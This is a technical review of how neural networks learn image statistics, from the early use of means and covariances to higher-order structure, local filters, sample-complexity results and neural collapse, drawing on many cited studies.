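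Despite the later drop, a trained network may still use means and covariances in photographs, where they agree with the shapes and textures. Gaussian images lack these shapes, and the network may react to the noise itself, for example by assigning all such images to the class with the roughest textures.

### What the early match leaves open

How much training fifty steps represents depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the optimiser, so step counts don't transfer from one experiment to another. Belrose and colleagues, for instance, trained most of their networks with a learning rate that rose over the first 2,000 steps and was still well below its maximum at step 512.

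The 50-step and 512-step figures also measure different things. The clone falls behind as soon as some other statistic improves accuracy on photographs. The grafting test peaks when low-order statistics most influence the network's predictions, which can be well after the network has begun to use other information. A Gaussian mixture therefore stops being an accurate substitute for the training data long before means and covariances stop affecting the predictions.

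Another weakness of the first experiment is that two networks with equal accuracy can make different predictions. If each classifies 40% of images correctly, they could be right about entirely different images. Starting both from the same weights makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Refinetti and colleagues themselves called for finer measures of how networks generalise.

An older study offers such a measure. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's success a linear classifier can explain. Let Y be the true label, F the network's prediction and L the linear classifier's prediction. Their measure is

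I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

The first term is the mutual information between F and Y, which is how much the network's prediction reveals about the label. The second is how much it still reveals once L is known. If the network is right only where the linear classifier already reveals the label, the second term is zero and the linear classifier explains all the information in the first.

The experiments used convolutional networks trained on two-class tasks, such as the digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9 in MNIST and the first five classes of CIFAR-10 against the last five. Until a network became as accurate as a linear classifier, the linear classifier explained most of the network's performance. At the end of this phase on the CIFAR-10 task, it explained 80%. A random classifier with the same accuracy would have explained 31%.

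The 80% figure is favourable because Nakkiran and colleagues picked, from several linear classifiers that did equally well on this task, the one that agreed best with the network. A linear classifier also isn't necessarily a Gaussian one, as the neuron on rectangles shows. Still, because they compared predictions image by image, their result makes it less likely that equal accuracies early in training are a coincidence.

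Nakkiran and colleagues also found that the linear classifier explained as much of the network's performance at the end of training as at the end of the first phase. So on real images, networks continue to classify correctly the examples that a linear classifier gets right. This supports the view that Belrose and colleagues' networks failed on synthetic images because other features overrode the low-order statistics.

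The cause of the bias is also uncertain. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, suggests that networks may prefer patterns that occur unusually often, and that in natural data low-order statistics happen to describe these patterns well. Experiments on photographs can't easily separate this explanation from the original one. The single-neuron calculation favours the original, because there the order of learning follows from the small initial weights. But it covers only a linear classifier on one artificial dataset.

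### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The evidence is weaker for datasets with many classes. Refinetti and colleagues repeated the Gaussian part of their experiment on CIFAR-100. The fully connected network and LeNet again performed about as well at first when trained on Gaussian data as when trained on real images, but the deeper networks did worse on Gaussian data from very early in training.

This could mean that deep networks start using higher-order statistics almost immediately when there are many similar classes, or it could result from a flaw in the clone. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, fewer than the 1,024 pixels in one colour channel. A covariance estimated from so few images has zero variance in more than half of all directions, although real images vary in them. A deep network trained on the clone could learn to rely on these directions and then fail on photographs. Shrinkage,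 which Belrose and colleagues used for their covariances, would reduce this problem.

Refinetti and colleagues did not test ImageNet, because their method would have required a generative network for each of its 1,000 classes. A Gaussian clone alone is easier to make, and *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) describes one for ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with 32-by-32-pixel images. This clone was made in the same way as the CIFAR-10 one, with a separate fit for each class and colour channel, but from only about 100 images per class. The paper used it to study which pixels a pruned network's neurons respond to, and did not compare accuracies.

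At full resolution, ImageNet has too few images per class to estimate the class covariances accurately. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so each covariance has about 11 billion distinct entries, and ImageNet supplies only about 1,300 training images per class. CIFARNet avoids this problem by using smaller images, broader classes and 20,000 images per class. Results on CIFARNet show that the order of learning extends to photographs from ImageNet, but not how long the Gaussian phase lasts with 1,000 classes.

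### Later tests

*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) separates low-order from higher-order statistics in another way, using the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). An edge appears where many waves line up, so it depends on the phases. In textures whose statistics are the same everywhere, the amplitudes determine the covariance, while the phases affect only higher-order statistics.

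In one experiment, a fully connected network with 30 hidden neurons was trained to distinguish 16-by-16-pixel patches of cotton photographs from patches of lace photographs. It was then tested on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases had been swapped between the two classes. Early in training, it did about equally well on both, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches, so it had begun to use phases as well. Both tests used the same network, so this result doesn't depend on comparing separately trained networks.

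In the same study, the covariance also affected how soon a network could learn from higher-order statistics. Ricci and colleagues trained networks on two altered versions of the textures. In one, they set every amplitude to 1, which makes the covariance isotropic, and in the other, they gave the lace patches the amplitudes of cotton patches. Only the phases distinguish the classes in both versions, but the networks learned much sooner with the real cotton amplitudes. ResNet18 showed the same difference on CIFAR-100 and on a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes.

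A covariance shared by all classes can therefore shorten the Gaussian phase of training, even though it carries no information about an image's class. This may be why networks learn the higher-order statistics of photographs so quickly. The theoretical models that predict a long delay often assume isotropic inputs, whereas most of the variance in photographs lies in a few broad patterns.

Quirke and Belrose also used an optimisation method to remove low-order differences between the classes from training images, without the backfiring described earlier. The method makes the class means and covariances nearly equal while changing each image as little as possible and keeping pixel values in range.

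They measured difficulty by the area under the learning curve, with the number of training examples on the horizontal axis and the loss on new images on the vertical one. A larger area means that a network needs more examples. For CIFAR-10 images with every pixel value rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the results were:

| Network | Original images | Means equalised | Means and covariances nearly equalised |
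|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.14 | 8.49 | 10.02 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.71 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.37 |
| Swin Transformer V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.29 |

The two simpler networks had the largest increases in the last column, 40% and 55%. For ConvNeXt the increase was about 5%, and the effect of the means alone was within the variation between runs. Modern convolutional networks can evidently learn almost as well from higher-order statistics, even though they use low-order ones first on ordinary images.

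The effect of the covariances was less consistent without the rescaling. Some convolutional networks then learned more easily from images with nearly equal means and covariances than from images with equal means only. Quirke and Belrose suspect that the additional editing acted like data augmentation, which varies training images to improve learning.

The same order appears without class labels. Bardone and colleagues found in 2026 that a diffusion model learning to remove noise from greyscale CIFAR-10 images did equally well on real images and on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance for about the first 1,000 training steps. After that, it did better on the real images.

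## What structure of images does a Gaussian mixture leave out?

A Gaussian mixture with one Gaussian per class leaves out any structure in a class's images that the pixel means and covariances don't determine. This includes sharp edges, the fixed range of pixel values, objects that move or bend without changing class, and parts that combine into a whole. Such structure can change the kind of filter a network learns, but in simple models, finding it takes far more examples than finding a difference in means or covariances.

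### Edges and pixel limits

A simple example is an image made of 32 pixels in a ring. Sixteen consecutive pixels are white (+1), the other sixteen are black (−1), and the white half starts at a random position. Each pixel has mean 0 and variance 1. Two pixels k places apart, with k up to 16, have covariance 1 − k/8.

A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance produces very different strips:

| | Two-tone strip | Matching Gaussian |
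|---|---|---|
| Average squared difference between neighbours | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Typical difference between neighbours | 0 at 30 places, 2 at the two edges | About 0.5 everywhere |
| Strips with a jump of 2 or more | All | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Pixels outside the range from −1 to +1 | None | 32% |

The covariance fixes the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels, but two large jumps or many small ones can give the same average. The two-tone strip has two sharp edges, while the grey level of the Gaussian strip changes irregularly by small amounts from pixel to pixel.

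The Fourier waves that make up the two-tone strip all cross zero at the edges, while those in the Gaussian strip have the same average strength but independent random phases. People also recognise pictures mostly by their phases. When Ricci and colleagues combined the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph, the result looked like a noisy picture of the bird.

### Moving objects and combined parts

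If two samples come from the same zero-mean Gaussian, their sum divided by √2 follows that Gaussian too, so overlaying them gives another equally typical sample. Images of real objects don't have this property. Overlaying two of the two-tone strips usually gives bands of black, grey and white, a combination that never occurs in the original data, and overlaying two photographs of a dog gives a double exposure.

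Extra clouds help only when there are few variations. A mixture of 32 very narrow clouds, one per position, would describe the strip almost perfectly. But an object that can appear at 100 positions, in 10 sizes and at 36 angles would need 36,000 clouds, about seven times the number of training images per class in CIFAR-10.

Parts of an object can also depend on each other in ways that can't be detected from any two of them. Suppose an object has three parts, each in one of two forms, +1 or −1. The product of the three is always +1 in class A and always −1 in class B. In both classes, each part takes either form equally often and any two parts are independent, so both classes have zero mean and identity covariance. Their Gaussian clones are therefore identical, and no classifier trained on the clones can beat guessing. Yet multiplying the three values identifies the class every time. The classes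 differ in their third cumulant, which is +1 in class A and −1 in class B.

### Local filters from sharp edges

In 2022, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, showed that sharp edges can change the filters a network learns, even when the covariance stays the same. They made synthetic images of 28 by 28 pixels by drawing a Gaussian image z and passing each pixel through an S-shaped function ψ:

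x = ψ(gz) / Z(g)

The gain g sets the sharpness. When g is small, ψ is almost a straight line and the image stays nearly Gaussian. When g is large, most pixels end up near one of two extreme values, with sharp edges between the regions. Z(g) keeps the variance of each pixel at 1. The statistics are the same at every position in the image, a property called translation invariance.

The two classes differed in the length scale of their pixel correlations, which was 2.8 pixels in one and 5.6 in the other. For comparison, Ingrosso and Goldt made a Gaussian dataset whose class covariances matched those of the sharpened images x, not those of the original z. Any difference in learning between the two datasets therefore had to come from higher-order statistics.

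They trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden neurons by one-pass SGD. Such a network has no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. To measure whether a neuron's weights concentrate on a small part of the image, they used the inverse participation ratio:

Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)²

The ratio equals 1 if a neuron uses a single pixel, 0.04 if it uses a patch of 25 pixels evenly, and about 0.001 if it uses all 784 evenly.

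| | Sharp-edged images | Gaussian images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Above 98% | Slightly lower |
| Neurons that detect long-range correlations (about half) | Weights concentrate in a small region | Weights form waves across the whole image |
| Neurons that detect short-range correlations | Rapidly oscillating waves | Rapidly oscillating waves |
| Inverse participation ratio | Rises during training for the local neurons | Stays near zero |

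Together, the local filters also cover the whole input. In a one-dimensional version with 100 pixels and 301 hidden neurons, the filters closely resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task. A convolutional network is built to apply each local filter at every position, whereas the fully connected network had to learn this arrangement from the data.

The two networks had almost the same accuracy, but the one trained on Gaussian data learned different filters from the one trained on images. Comparing only their accuracies would have missed most of this difference.

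### How the edges make filters local

Ingrosso and Goldt traced the effect to the fourth cumulant by studying a single neuron with a cubic activation function. With a small learning rate, its weights follow

dw/dt = average over classes of [a K w + b κ₄(w, w, w)]

Here K is the class covariance, κ₄ is the fourth cumulant, and a and b are coefficients; a also depends on the current weights and the class. For Gaussian data, κ₄ is zero. The remaining term strengthens or weakens each wave separately, and the weights end up as a sum of a few waves. When Ingrosso and Goldt solved the equation with κ₄ included, the weights became more local as the gain increased, whereas without κ₄ they stayed spread out at every gain.

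In another experiment, with eight hidden neurons and 400 inputs, equations based on Gaussian equivalence at first correctly predicted the test error on the sharp-edged data. They failed after about 100 training examples per input dimension, just as the filters became local. The output of a filter that covers many distant pixels is close to Gaussian, but the output of a local filter keeps the two-peaked distribution of the pixel values.

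Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, asked which kinds of non-Gaussian data have this effect. For translation-invariant data whose distant pixels are nearly independent, they found that it depends on the excess kurtosis of single pixel values. Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance. It is zero for a Gaussian and reaches its minimum of −2 for a pixel equally likely to be +1 or −1. If it is sufficiently negative, the push on each weight grows more than proportionally with the weights around it, so a region whose weights start slightly larger outgrows the others. If it is sufficiently positive, the weights stay spread out.

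This matched their simulations, in which a single neuron became local when the excess kurtosis was negative and not when it was positive, across 30 random starts and two families of data. In 26 of 28 runs on data with pixels of ±1, their approximate equation also predicted exactly where the filter would form.

Data can be far from Gaussian without producing local filters. Lufkin and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the covariances, a single neuron learns only waves if the same random scale multiplies all the pixels of a translation-invariant Gaussian input. Differences in contrast between images, which can change a linear classifier's error, would therefore not produce local filters in this model.

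These results explain local filters in a synthetic task, but they don't fully explain them in networks trained on photographs. Fully connected networks trained on ordinary image datasets don't develop convolution-like filters without help, such as pruning (removing weak connections) or special penalties. Too little data may be one reason, since the one-dimensional experiment used 10 million examples, 200 times as many as CIFAR-10 has. The filters that Lufkin and colleagues found also had no preferred orientation, while many filters in convolutional networks trained on photographs respond to edges at a particular angle.

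### How many examples a hidden direction takes

Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, note that removing the higher cumulants from the CIFAR-10 training images lowered the test accuracy of deep networks by up to 65 percentage points. To find out how hard this higher-order structure is to learn, they studied a task in which the classes differ only in that structure.

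In their spiked-cumulant task, inputs of class −1 are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions. Inputs of class +1 have the same distribution except along one hidden direction u, where

u·x = (√β ν + z) / √(1 + β)

Here ν is +1 or −1 with equal probability, z is standard Gaussian noise, and β sets how non-Gaussian the data are along u. Dividing by √(1 + β) makes the variance 1, so both classes have mean zero and identity covariance. With β = 10, the value used for training, u·x has two peaks near ±0.95. A classifier that knows u should choose class +1 when |u·x| is between about 0.60 and 1.50, and will be wrong on about 29% of inputs.

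Finding u is the hard part. Székely and colleagues compared this with a simpler task in which class +1 is Gaussian with extra variance along u:

| | Extra variance along u | Non-Gaussian shape along u |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed with unlimited computing time | About d | About d |
| Examples needed by efficient algorithms | About d | About d² |
| Neural networks in experiments | Learn from about d | Learn from about d² |
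| Random features in experiments | Learn from about d² | Still guess at d² |

With about d examples, one can find the non-Gaussian direction only by testing exponentially many candidates. The figure of d² examples for efficient algorithms rests on an unproved but widely used conjecture about which problems such algorithms can solve. Random features fail because, with d² examples, they can learn only a quadratic approximation of the optimal rule, which is useless when the classes have equal means and covariances. The networks succeed because they can turn their first-layer weights towards u.

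The gap also appeared when one class consisted of Ingrosso and Goldt's sharp-edged inputs and the other of matching Gaussian inputs. In 20 dimensions, a network with a freely trained first layer learned the task, but one whose first layer barely changed failed even with 20,000 training examples.

A single neuron trained by one-pass SGD needs more than d² examples. *Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) derives this bound from an earlier theorem by Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath. A rough calculation gives the same exponent. Let α be the overlap between u and the neuron's weights, scaled to length 1. At a random start, α is about 1/√d. If the signal is in the fourth cumulant, each example increases α by about (δ/d)α³, where δ is the learning rate. This increase is tiny at first, so leaving the starting region takes about d²/δ examples.

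Each example also adds random noise of about δ/d to the overlap α. After n examples the noise has grown to δ√n/d, which stays below the initial overlap only if n is at most d/δ². With n = d²/δ, δ can be at most 1/d, so n is about d³. If the signal is in the covariance, the push is proportional to α instead of α³, so the overlap grows exponentially and d log² d examples are enough.

### Independent component analysis

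The same difficulty arises without labels. Independent component analysis (ICA) first rescales the data so that the covariance is the identity, then finds the directions along which the data are least Gaussian. On patches of natural images, it produces filters that respond to edges at a particular place and angle, much like those in the first layer of a convolutional network.

Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, used the spiked direction from the previous task to compare algorithms. FastICA, the most widely used one, needs about d⁴ examples to find the direction in a single step, while one-pass SGD needs about d³. They proved that SGD needs only about d², the limit for efficient algorithms, if it minimises a smoothed loss, which averages the original loss over a wide region around the current weights. This gives SGD a slope to follow where the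 original loss is almost flat. SGD reaches d² only if the measure of non-Gaussianity suits the data, which usually can't be known in advance.

Ignoring constant factors, the requirements in the dimension of CIFAR-10 would be:

| Signal and method | Examples | With d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance, one-pass SGD | d log² d | 200,000 |
| Fourth cumulant, best efficient algorithms | d² | 9 million |
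| Fourth cumulant, one-pass SGD | d³ | 29 billion |
| Fourth cumulant, FastICA | d⁴ | 89 trillion |

FastICA needed far fewer than d⁴ examples on real images. In the 2025 study, it made no progress on ImageNet patches with 2d examples but found a non-Gaussian direction with 2d². A likely reason is that image patches are more strongly non-Gaussian than the model's data. The fourth moment was more than twice as large along the filters FastICA found as along random directions.

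Deep networks trained on photographs also learn higher-order structure quickly. Refinetti and colleagues' ResNet18 pulled ahead of its Gaussian-trained counterpart after 50 steps, which is only 6,400 images, or about 2d. In three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, Ricci and colleagues found that the excess kurtosis of first-layer outputs rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as edge filters formed.

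### Why images may be easier

Bardone and Goldt proposed that the covariance can help a network learn the higher-order structure. In their model, class +1 has extra variance along a direction u and a non-Gaussian shape along another direction v. A Gaussian variable λ sets an input's position along u, and a variable ν = ±1 determines which peak it belongs to along v. In a photograph, the same object could affect both the broad pattern of light and dark and the positions of edges, so variables of this kind are plausibly correlated.

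If λ and ν are independent, a neuron trained by one-pass SGD with a small learning rate still needs at least about d³ examples to find v. If they are positively correlated, about d log² d can be enough for both directions. Early in training, the overlap α_v with v then follows

dα_v/dt ≈ c₁α_u + c₂α_v³

where α_u is the overlap with u. Without correlation c₁ is zero, and only the tiny cubic term remains. With correlation, α_v grows along with α_u. For a single neuron, the proof requires the two overlaps to start with the same sign, which happens in half of random starts. Wide networks did not have this problem in simulations. In 128 dimensions, a network with 512 hidden neurons began to use the non-Gaussian structure after about 10,000 steps when the variables were correlated, and only after more than a million when they were not.

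The correlation also makes v visible in the covariance, so the network might have been learning only a larger difference in covariance. Bardone and Goldt checked this by testing the network on Gaussian data with the same covariance. The results on the two datasets diverged after about 10,000 steps, so the network was using higher-order statistics by then. On CIFAR-10, the test loss of a similar network also fell smoothly, without the long plateaus of the uncorrelated model. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish that images contain such correlations.

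Ricci and colleagues' 2026 work on phases suggests another shortcut, which works even if the classes have the same covariance. In their model, the classes differ only in the phase of one wave. They proved that with isotropic inputs in N dimensions, one-pass SGD fails with far fewer than N³ examples and succeeds with somewhat more than N³ log² N.

With anisotropic inputs, the signal in the loss is proportional to λ²α⁴, where λ is now the variance of the wave that carries the class information. At a random start, α⁴ is about 1/N². If λ is about √N, the signal rises to 1/N, as large as a signal in the covariance would be. Ricci and colleagues therefore expect SGD to need only slightly more than N examples, but this is a conjecture because they did not calculate the effect of random fluctuations. The conjecture also depends on the class information lying in a high-variance direction, and the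 edges of real objects involve fine waves too, which have little variance.

### Models with more structure

Several synthetic datasets add some of the missing structure directly, but they are harder to analyse than a Gaussian mixture. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, introduced the hidden manifold model to represent the fact that images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Earlier estimates put the number of independent directions of variation near a typical image at about 14 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. The model draws D hidden coordinates c from a Gaussian and turns them into an input with N values:

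x = f(cF/√D)

The matrix F spreads the coordinates c over the pixels, and the function f bends the result into a curved surface. A second network computes the label from c, so the label depends on the image's position on the surface.

Goldt and colleagues derived equations that describe a two-layer network throughout one-pass SGD. The equations hold only if D grows in proportion to N, whereas images have a small D. The network's weights must also be spread over many pixels, so that each hidden neuron receives a nearly Gaussian input. The local filters of Ingrosso and Goldt violate this condition, so the exact theory doesn't cover networks that exploit the model's non-Gaussian inputs in this way.

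The random hierarchy model represents how parts combine. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes it as a kind of grammar. A class label produces s high-level features, each of these produces s features at the next level, and so on through L levels, which gives an input of s^L features. At each step, a feature can take any of m alternative forms, like synonyms of a word. With s = 2, L = 3 and m = 3, an input has only 8 features, but each class has 3⁷ = 2,187 versions.

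A network can classify such inputs by learning at each level that different forms mean the same thing. According to *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a thesis that includes this model, this is how deep convolutional networks avoid needing a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension. The model gives an estimate of how many examples a task requires, but unlike Gaussian mixtures, it doesn't give a closed set of equations for the whole course of training. Its inputs are also discrete symbols in a fixed tree, so it leaves out brightness, smooth movement and partly hidden objects.

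The adjustable-cumulant model in *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* is more general. It passes Gaussian variables through a polynomial. In the simplest case, each input value is

x = c₀ + c₁z + c₂(z² − 1) + c₃(z³ − 3z)

The data are Gaussian when c₂ = c₃ = 0, and nonzero values of these coefficients add skewness and kurtosis. A single coefficient can affect more than one cumulant. The variance is c₁² + 2c₂² + 6c₃², so changing c₂ alters the variance as well as the skewness.

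The paper also states that suitable coefficients exist for any choice of the first few cumulants, which can't be true in general. If the variance is 1, none of c₁, c₂ and c₃ can exceed 1 in size, so the skewness has an upper limit. The skewness of a pixel can exceed any such limit if the pixel is white in few enough images. The paper gives no equations for how learning proceeds, so its conclusions about training come from simulations.

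Its test on Fashion-MNIST used a single class, T-shirts and tops. A GAN learned to generate images of this class from 100 Gaussian variables, and a fifth-degree polynomial then replaced the S-shaped function in its generator. A network with 512 hidden neurons learned to distinguish the generated images from standard Gaussian noise, relying first on means and covariances and later on higher-order statistics.

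This is the usual order of learning, but the task was much easier than image classification. T-shirts differ from noise in their average image and in almost every correlation between pixels, whereas the Fashion-MNIST classes of shirts and T-shirts have much more in common. The polynomial is also unbounded, unlike the S-shaped function it replaced, so the generated images can contain pixel values that no photograph has.

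## Do the features inside a trained network form a Gaussian mixture?

A network's features are the numbers its last hidden layer computes from an image. They may be much closer to a Gaussian mixture than the pixels are, because each layer combines many values and training draws images of the same class together. But the evidence that they form one is limited, and comes mostly from computer-generated images and from networks trained to produce Gaussian features.

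### Why features are a better candidate than pixels

Photographs of one class show objects in many positions, sizes and colours, so a single Gaussian can't describe their pixels. Training a classifier removes many of these differences from the features, because they don't help to identify the class. In networks such as ResNet18, each feature is also an average over positions in the image, and averages tend to be closer to Gaussian than the values being averaged.

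However, ReLU features can't be exactly Gaussian, because a ReLU never gives a negative output. A class may also keep several clusters. *ProtoSeam* checked a network's features on ImageNet and found a second cluster in 706 of 1,000 classes.

The last layer of a network is a linear classifier applied to the features. If the features formed a Gaussian mixture, the equations for linear classifiers on mixtures would predict this layer's error from the class means and covariances. These predictions would help engineers who keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a new last layer for a new task. Gaussian-mixture features would not explain how the earlier layers learned them or justify replacing the pixels of photographs with Gaussian random numbers.

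In 2021, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues tested the features of a Fashion-MNIST network and found that a single Gaussian predicted the squared error but not the share of mistakes.

### Features of generated images

In *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data...*, Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020) studied the Gram matrix of the features, which contains the inner product of every pair of feature vectors. They argued that, for GAN images, this matrix behaves as if the features came from a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances. Several standard methods, including support vector machines and spectral clustering, use the data only through this matrix.

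The argument relies on a property called concentration. Let f be any function that is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its value never changes by more than the distance its input moves. A random vector x is concentrated if, for every such f,

P(|f(x) − E[f(x)]| > t) ≤ C exp(−(t/σ)^q)

where C, σ and q don't depend on the dimension. Length is one such function. A standard Gaussian vector in 3,072 dimensions has a length of about 55, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The argument then has four steps:

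1. Standard Gaussian vectors are concentrated, with q = 2.
2. A Lipschitz function of a concentrated vector is also concentrated. If the function can stretch distances by a factor L, σ grows by the same factor.
3. A GAN turns Gaussian noise into an image through layers that are all Lipschitz, such as convolutions, ReLU and pooling. The network that computes the features consists of the same kinds of layers, so the features of GAN images are concentrated too.
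4. For a mixture of concentrated vectors, the eigenvalues and leading eigenvectors of the Gram matrix approach those of the matching Gaussian mixture as the numbers of images and features grow at a fixed ratio.

Seddik and colleagues checked the result on images from BigGAN, a large image generator, using several popular networks to compute the features. In simulations, the result also held for real ImageNet photographs.

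GAN images are an easier case because a GAN generates them from Gaussian noise. No theorem guarantees that photographs are concentrated, and differences in contrast are one reason to doubt it. If a single random number scales a whole image, the image's length varies in proportion to √d, far more than concentration allows. A GAN can reproduce this variation only if a small change in its noise can change every pixel, which requires a large Lipschitz constant L.

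The theorem needs L to stay bounded as the layers get wider, and Seddik and colleagues showed that a common way of limiting the weights keeps it bounded in a simplified model of training. But their bound on L is multiplied by another factor for each layer. With 100 units per layer, a learning rate of 1/100 and a cap of 1 on how much each layer's weights can stretch an input, that factor is about √2, so the bound for 20 layers is about 1,000. This is too large to guarantee much at realistic sizes, so the experiments are better evidence for ordinary networks than the bound is.

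A matching Gram matrix also doesn't guarantee a matching error rate. Mai and Liao give an example with uniform noise in the informative factor. The theorem covers this example because independent uniform variables are concentrated, but the error rate differs from that on the matching Gaussian mixture. So the features of GAN images could have the Gram matrix of a Gaussian mixture and still give a linear classifier a different error rate.

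### Neural collapse

Late in training, features often become much simpler than a general Gaussian mixture. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined networks that had already reached zero training error and continued to train. They observed a pattern that they called neural collapse:

- The features of training images in the same class converge to their class mean.
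- The class means, measured from their overall average, become equally long and equally far apart in angle. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1), so ten classes are about 96 degrees apart.
- The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

The first property is the one that researchers measure most often. Let Σ_W be the average covariance of the features within a class, and Σ_B the covariance of the class means. One measure is

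(1/K) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

where † denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions in which it isn't zero. Another is Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B). Both fall to zero under full collapse, but before that they can disagree. Suppose two classes have 512 features, isotropic noise and means ±μ with ‖μ‖/σ = 6. The first measure is 0.014, because it counts only the noise along the line between the means. The second counts the noise in all 512 directions and is about 14.

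Fully collapsed features are a Gaussian mixture only in the trivial sense that each component has zero covariance. Before collapse is complete, the distribution of a class's features can have any shape as they shrink towards their mean, so a small value on either measure doesn't show that the features are Gaussian.

Papyan and colleagues described the features of training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the features of test images did not collapse in the same way for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The features of test images can therefore still have a covariance worth modelling after those of the training images have collapsed. In several of their settings, networks with more collapse on the training set did worse on test images or when transferred to a new task.

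### Theories that leave out the data

Most theories of neural collapse treat the features as free variables. They choose the matrix H of all training features and the last-layer weights W to minimise

(1/N) loss(WᵀH, Y) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖²

where Y holds the labels of the N training examples. The idea is that a large enough network can produce any features at all. The solution of this problem is collapsed, but the images don't appear anywhere in it. The theory therefore makes the same prediction for photographs, for noise and for photographs with shuffled labels.

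Studying how the data matter requires restoring the inputs to the model. Gaussian mixtures are convenient for this because their separation, dimension and sample size can vary independently. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (Hong and Ling, 2024) does this for ReLU networks without bias terms. Since ReLU features can't be negative, the class means in its version of collapse are at right angles to one another.

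In a two-layer network, collapse requires each hidden neuron to respond to at most one class, and to respond equally to all of that class's training examples. For every class there must be a weight vector β with

β·x = 1 for its n training examples, and β·x ≤ 0 for all the others

This is a set of n equations and (K − 1)n inequalities in d unknowns. For a mixture of K Gaussians with isotropic noise, Hong and Ling found the following:

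| Input dimension d | Can a two-layer network collapse? |
|---|---|
| Below n | No, however wide it is |
| Between n and about (K + 1)n/2 | Yes, if the noise is small enough |
| Above about (K + 1)n/2 | Yes, with high probability at any noise level |
| Kn or more | Yes, always |

The value (K + 1)n/2 comes from counting unknowns and constraints. The n equations determine n of the d unknowns, which leaves d − n free to satisfy (K − 1)n inequalities. Random inequalities of this kind can usually all be satisfied if there are fewer than two per free unknown, so d − n must be at least (K − 1)n/2, which means d must be at least (K + 1)n/2.

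For two classes with means ±μ, a sufficient condition in the second row is, up to a constant factor,

σ/‖μ‖ ≤ √((d − n)/(d log n))

With 300 examples per class, the right-hand side rises from 0.13 to 0.22 as d increases from 330 to 420. Hong and Ling checked by computer whether a suitable β existed and found that their formulas, including this condition, only approximated the true boundary. At high noise, however, the change came very close to d = 1.5n, as predicted for two classes.

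CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and 3,072 pixel values per image, so it falls in the first row. That row applies to real images as well as Gaussian ones, unless some weighted sum of the pixels has exactly the same nonzero value for every image of a class. Hong and Ling proved that an extra layer removes this obstacle, because a three-layer network can collapse on almost any dataset if its first layer is wide enough, even when that layer's weights are random. The required width is on the order of N log N times a factor that depends on the data.

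These results describe the lowest point of the loss, which training may not reach. Hong and Ling also trained two-layer networks on two-class mixtures for 100,000 passes through the data. When σ/‖μ‖ was 0.18, the first collapse measure fell below 0.0001 in every case except d = 1.1n. When this ratio was 0.8 or more, adding dimensions hardly brought the networks closer to collapse, although a collapsed solution existed for most of the dimensions they tried. On 5,000 Fashion-MNIST images, three-layer networks came closer to collapse as their first layer grew to 20,000 units, but did not fully reach it.

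Collapse also doesn't imply a low test error. With 500 examples per class in 1,000 dimensions and ‖μ‖/σ = 0.5, a collapsed solution always exists because d = Kn. But by Lelarge and Miolane's formula, no method can achieve an expected error below about 41% in this setting. When there is little noise, however, a collapsed classifier exists whose error is at most on the order of 1/n², as Hong and Ling proved.

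### Kernels and wide networks

Kothapalli and Tirer (2024), in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, tried to predict the amount of collapse from kernels, which give the inner product of two inputs' features. One kernel describes an infinitely wide network with random weights. Another, the neural tangent kernel, describes training with such small steps that the features hardly change. If training causes collapse, the second kernel should give more collapsed features than the first.

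For one-dimensional Gaussian classes on opposite sides of zero, the tangent kernel and the random network's kernel gave the same expected collapse with ReLU, because both are proportional to the product of two inputs when the inputs have the same sign, and zero when they have opposite signs. In experiments with up to 128 dimensions, the tangent kernel again showed no more collapse than the random network. To explain collapse, a theory therefore has to let the features adapt to the data.

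The ratio of within-class to between-class variance depended strongly on the activation function. In one dimension, it was about 0.11 with ReLU and 0.008 with the error function, an S-shaped curve. The error function is nearly flat far from zero, so it gives almost the same output for all inputs that are far from zero on the same side.

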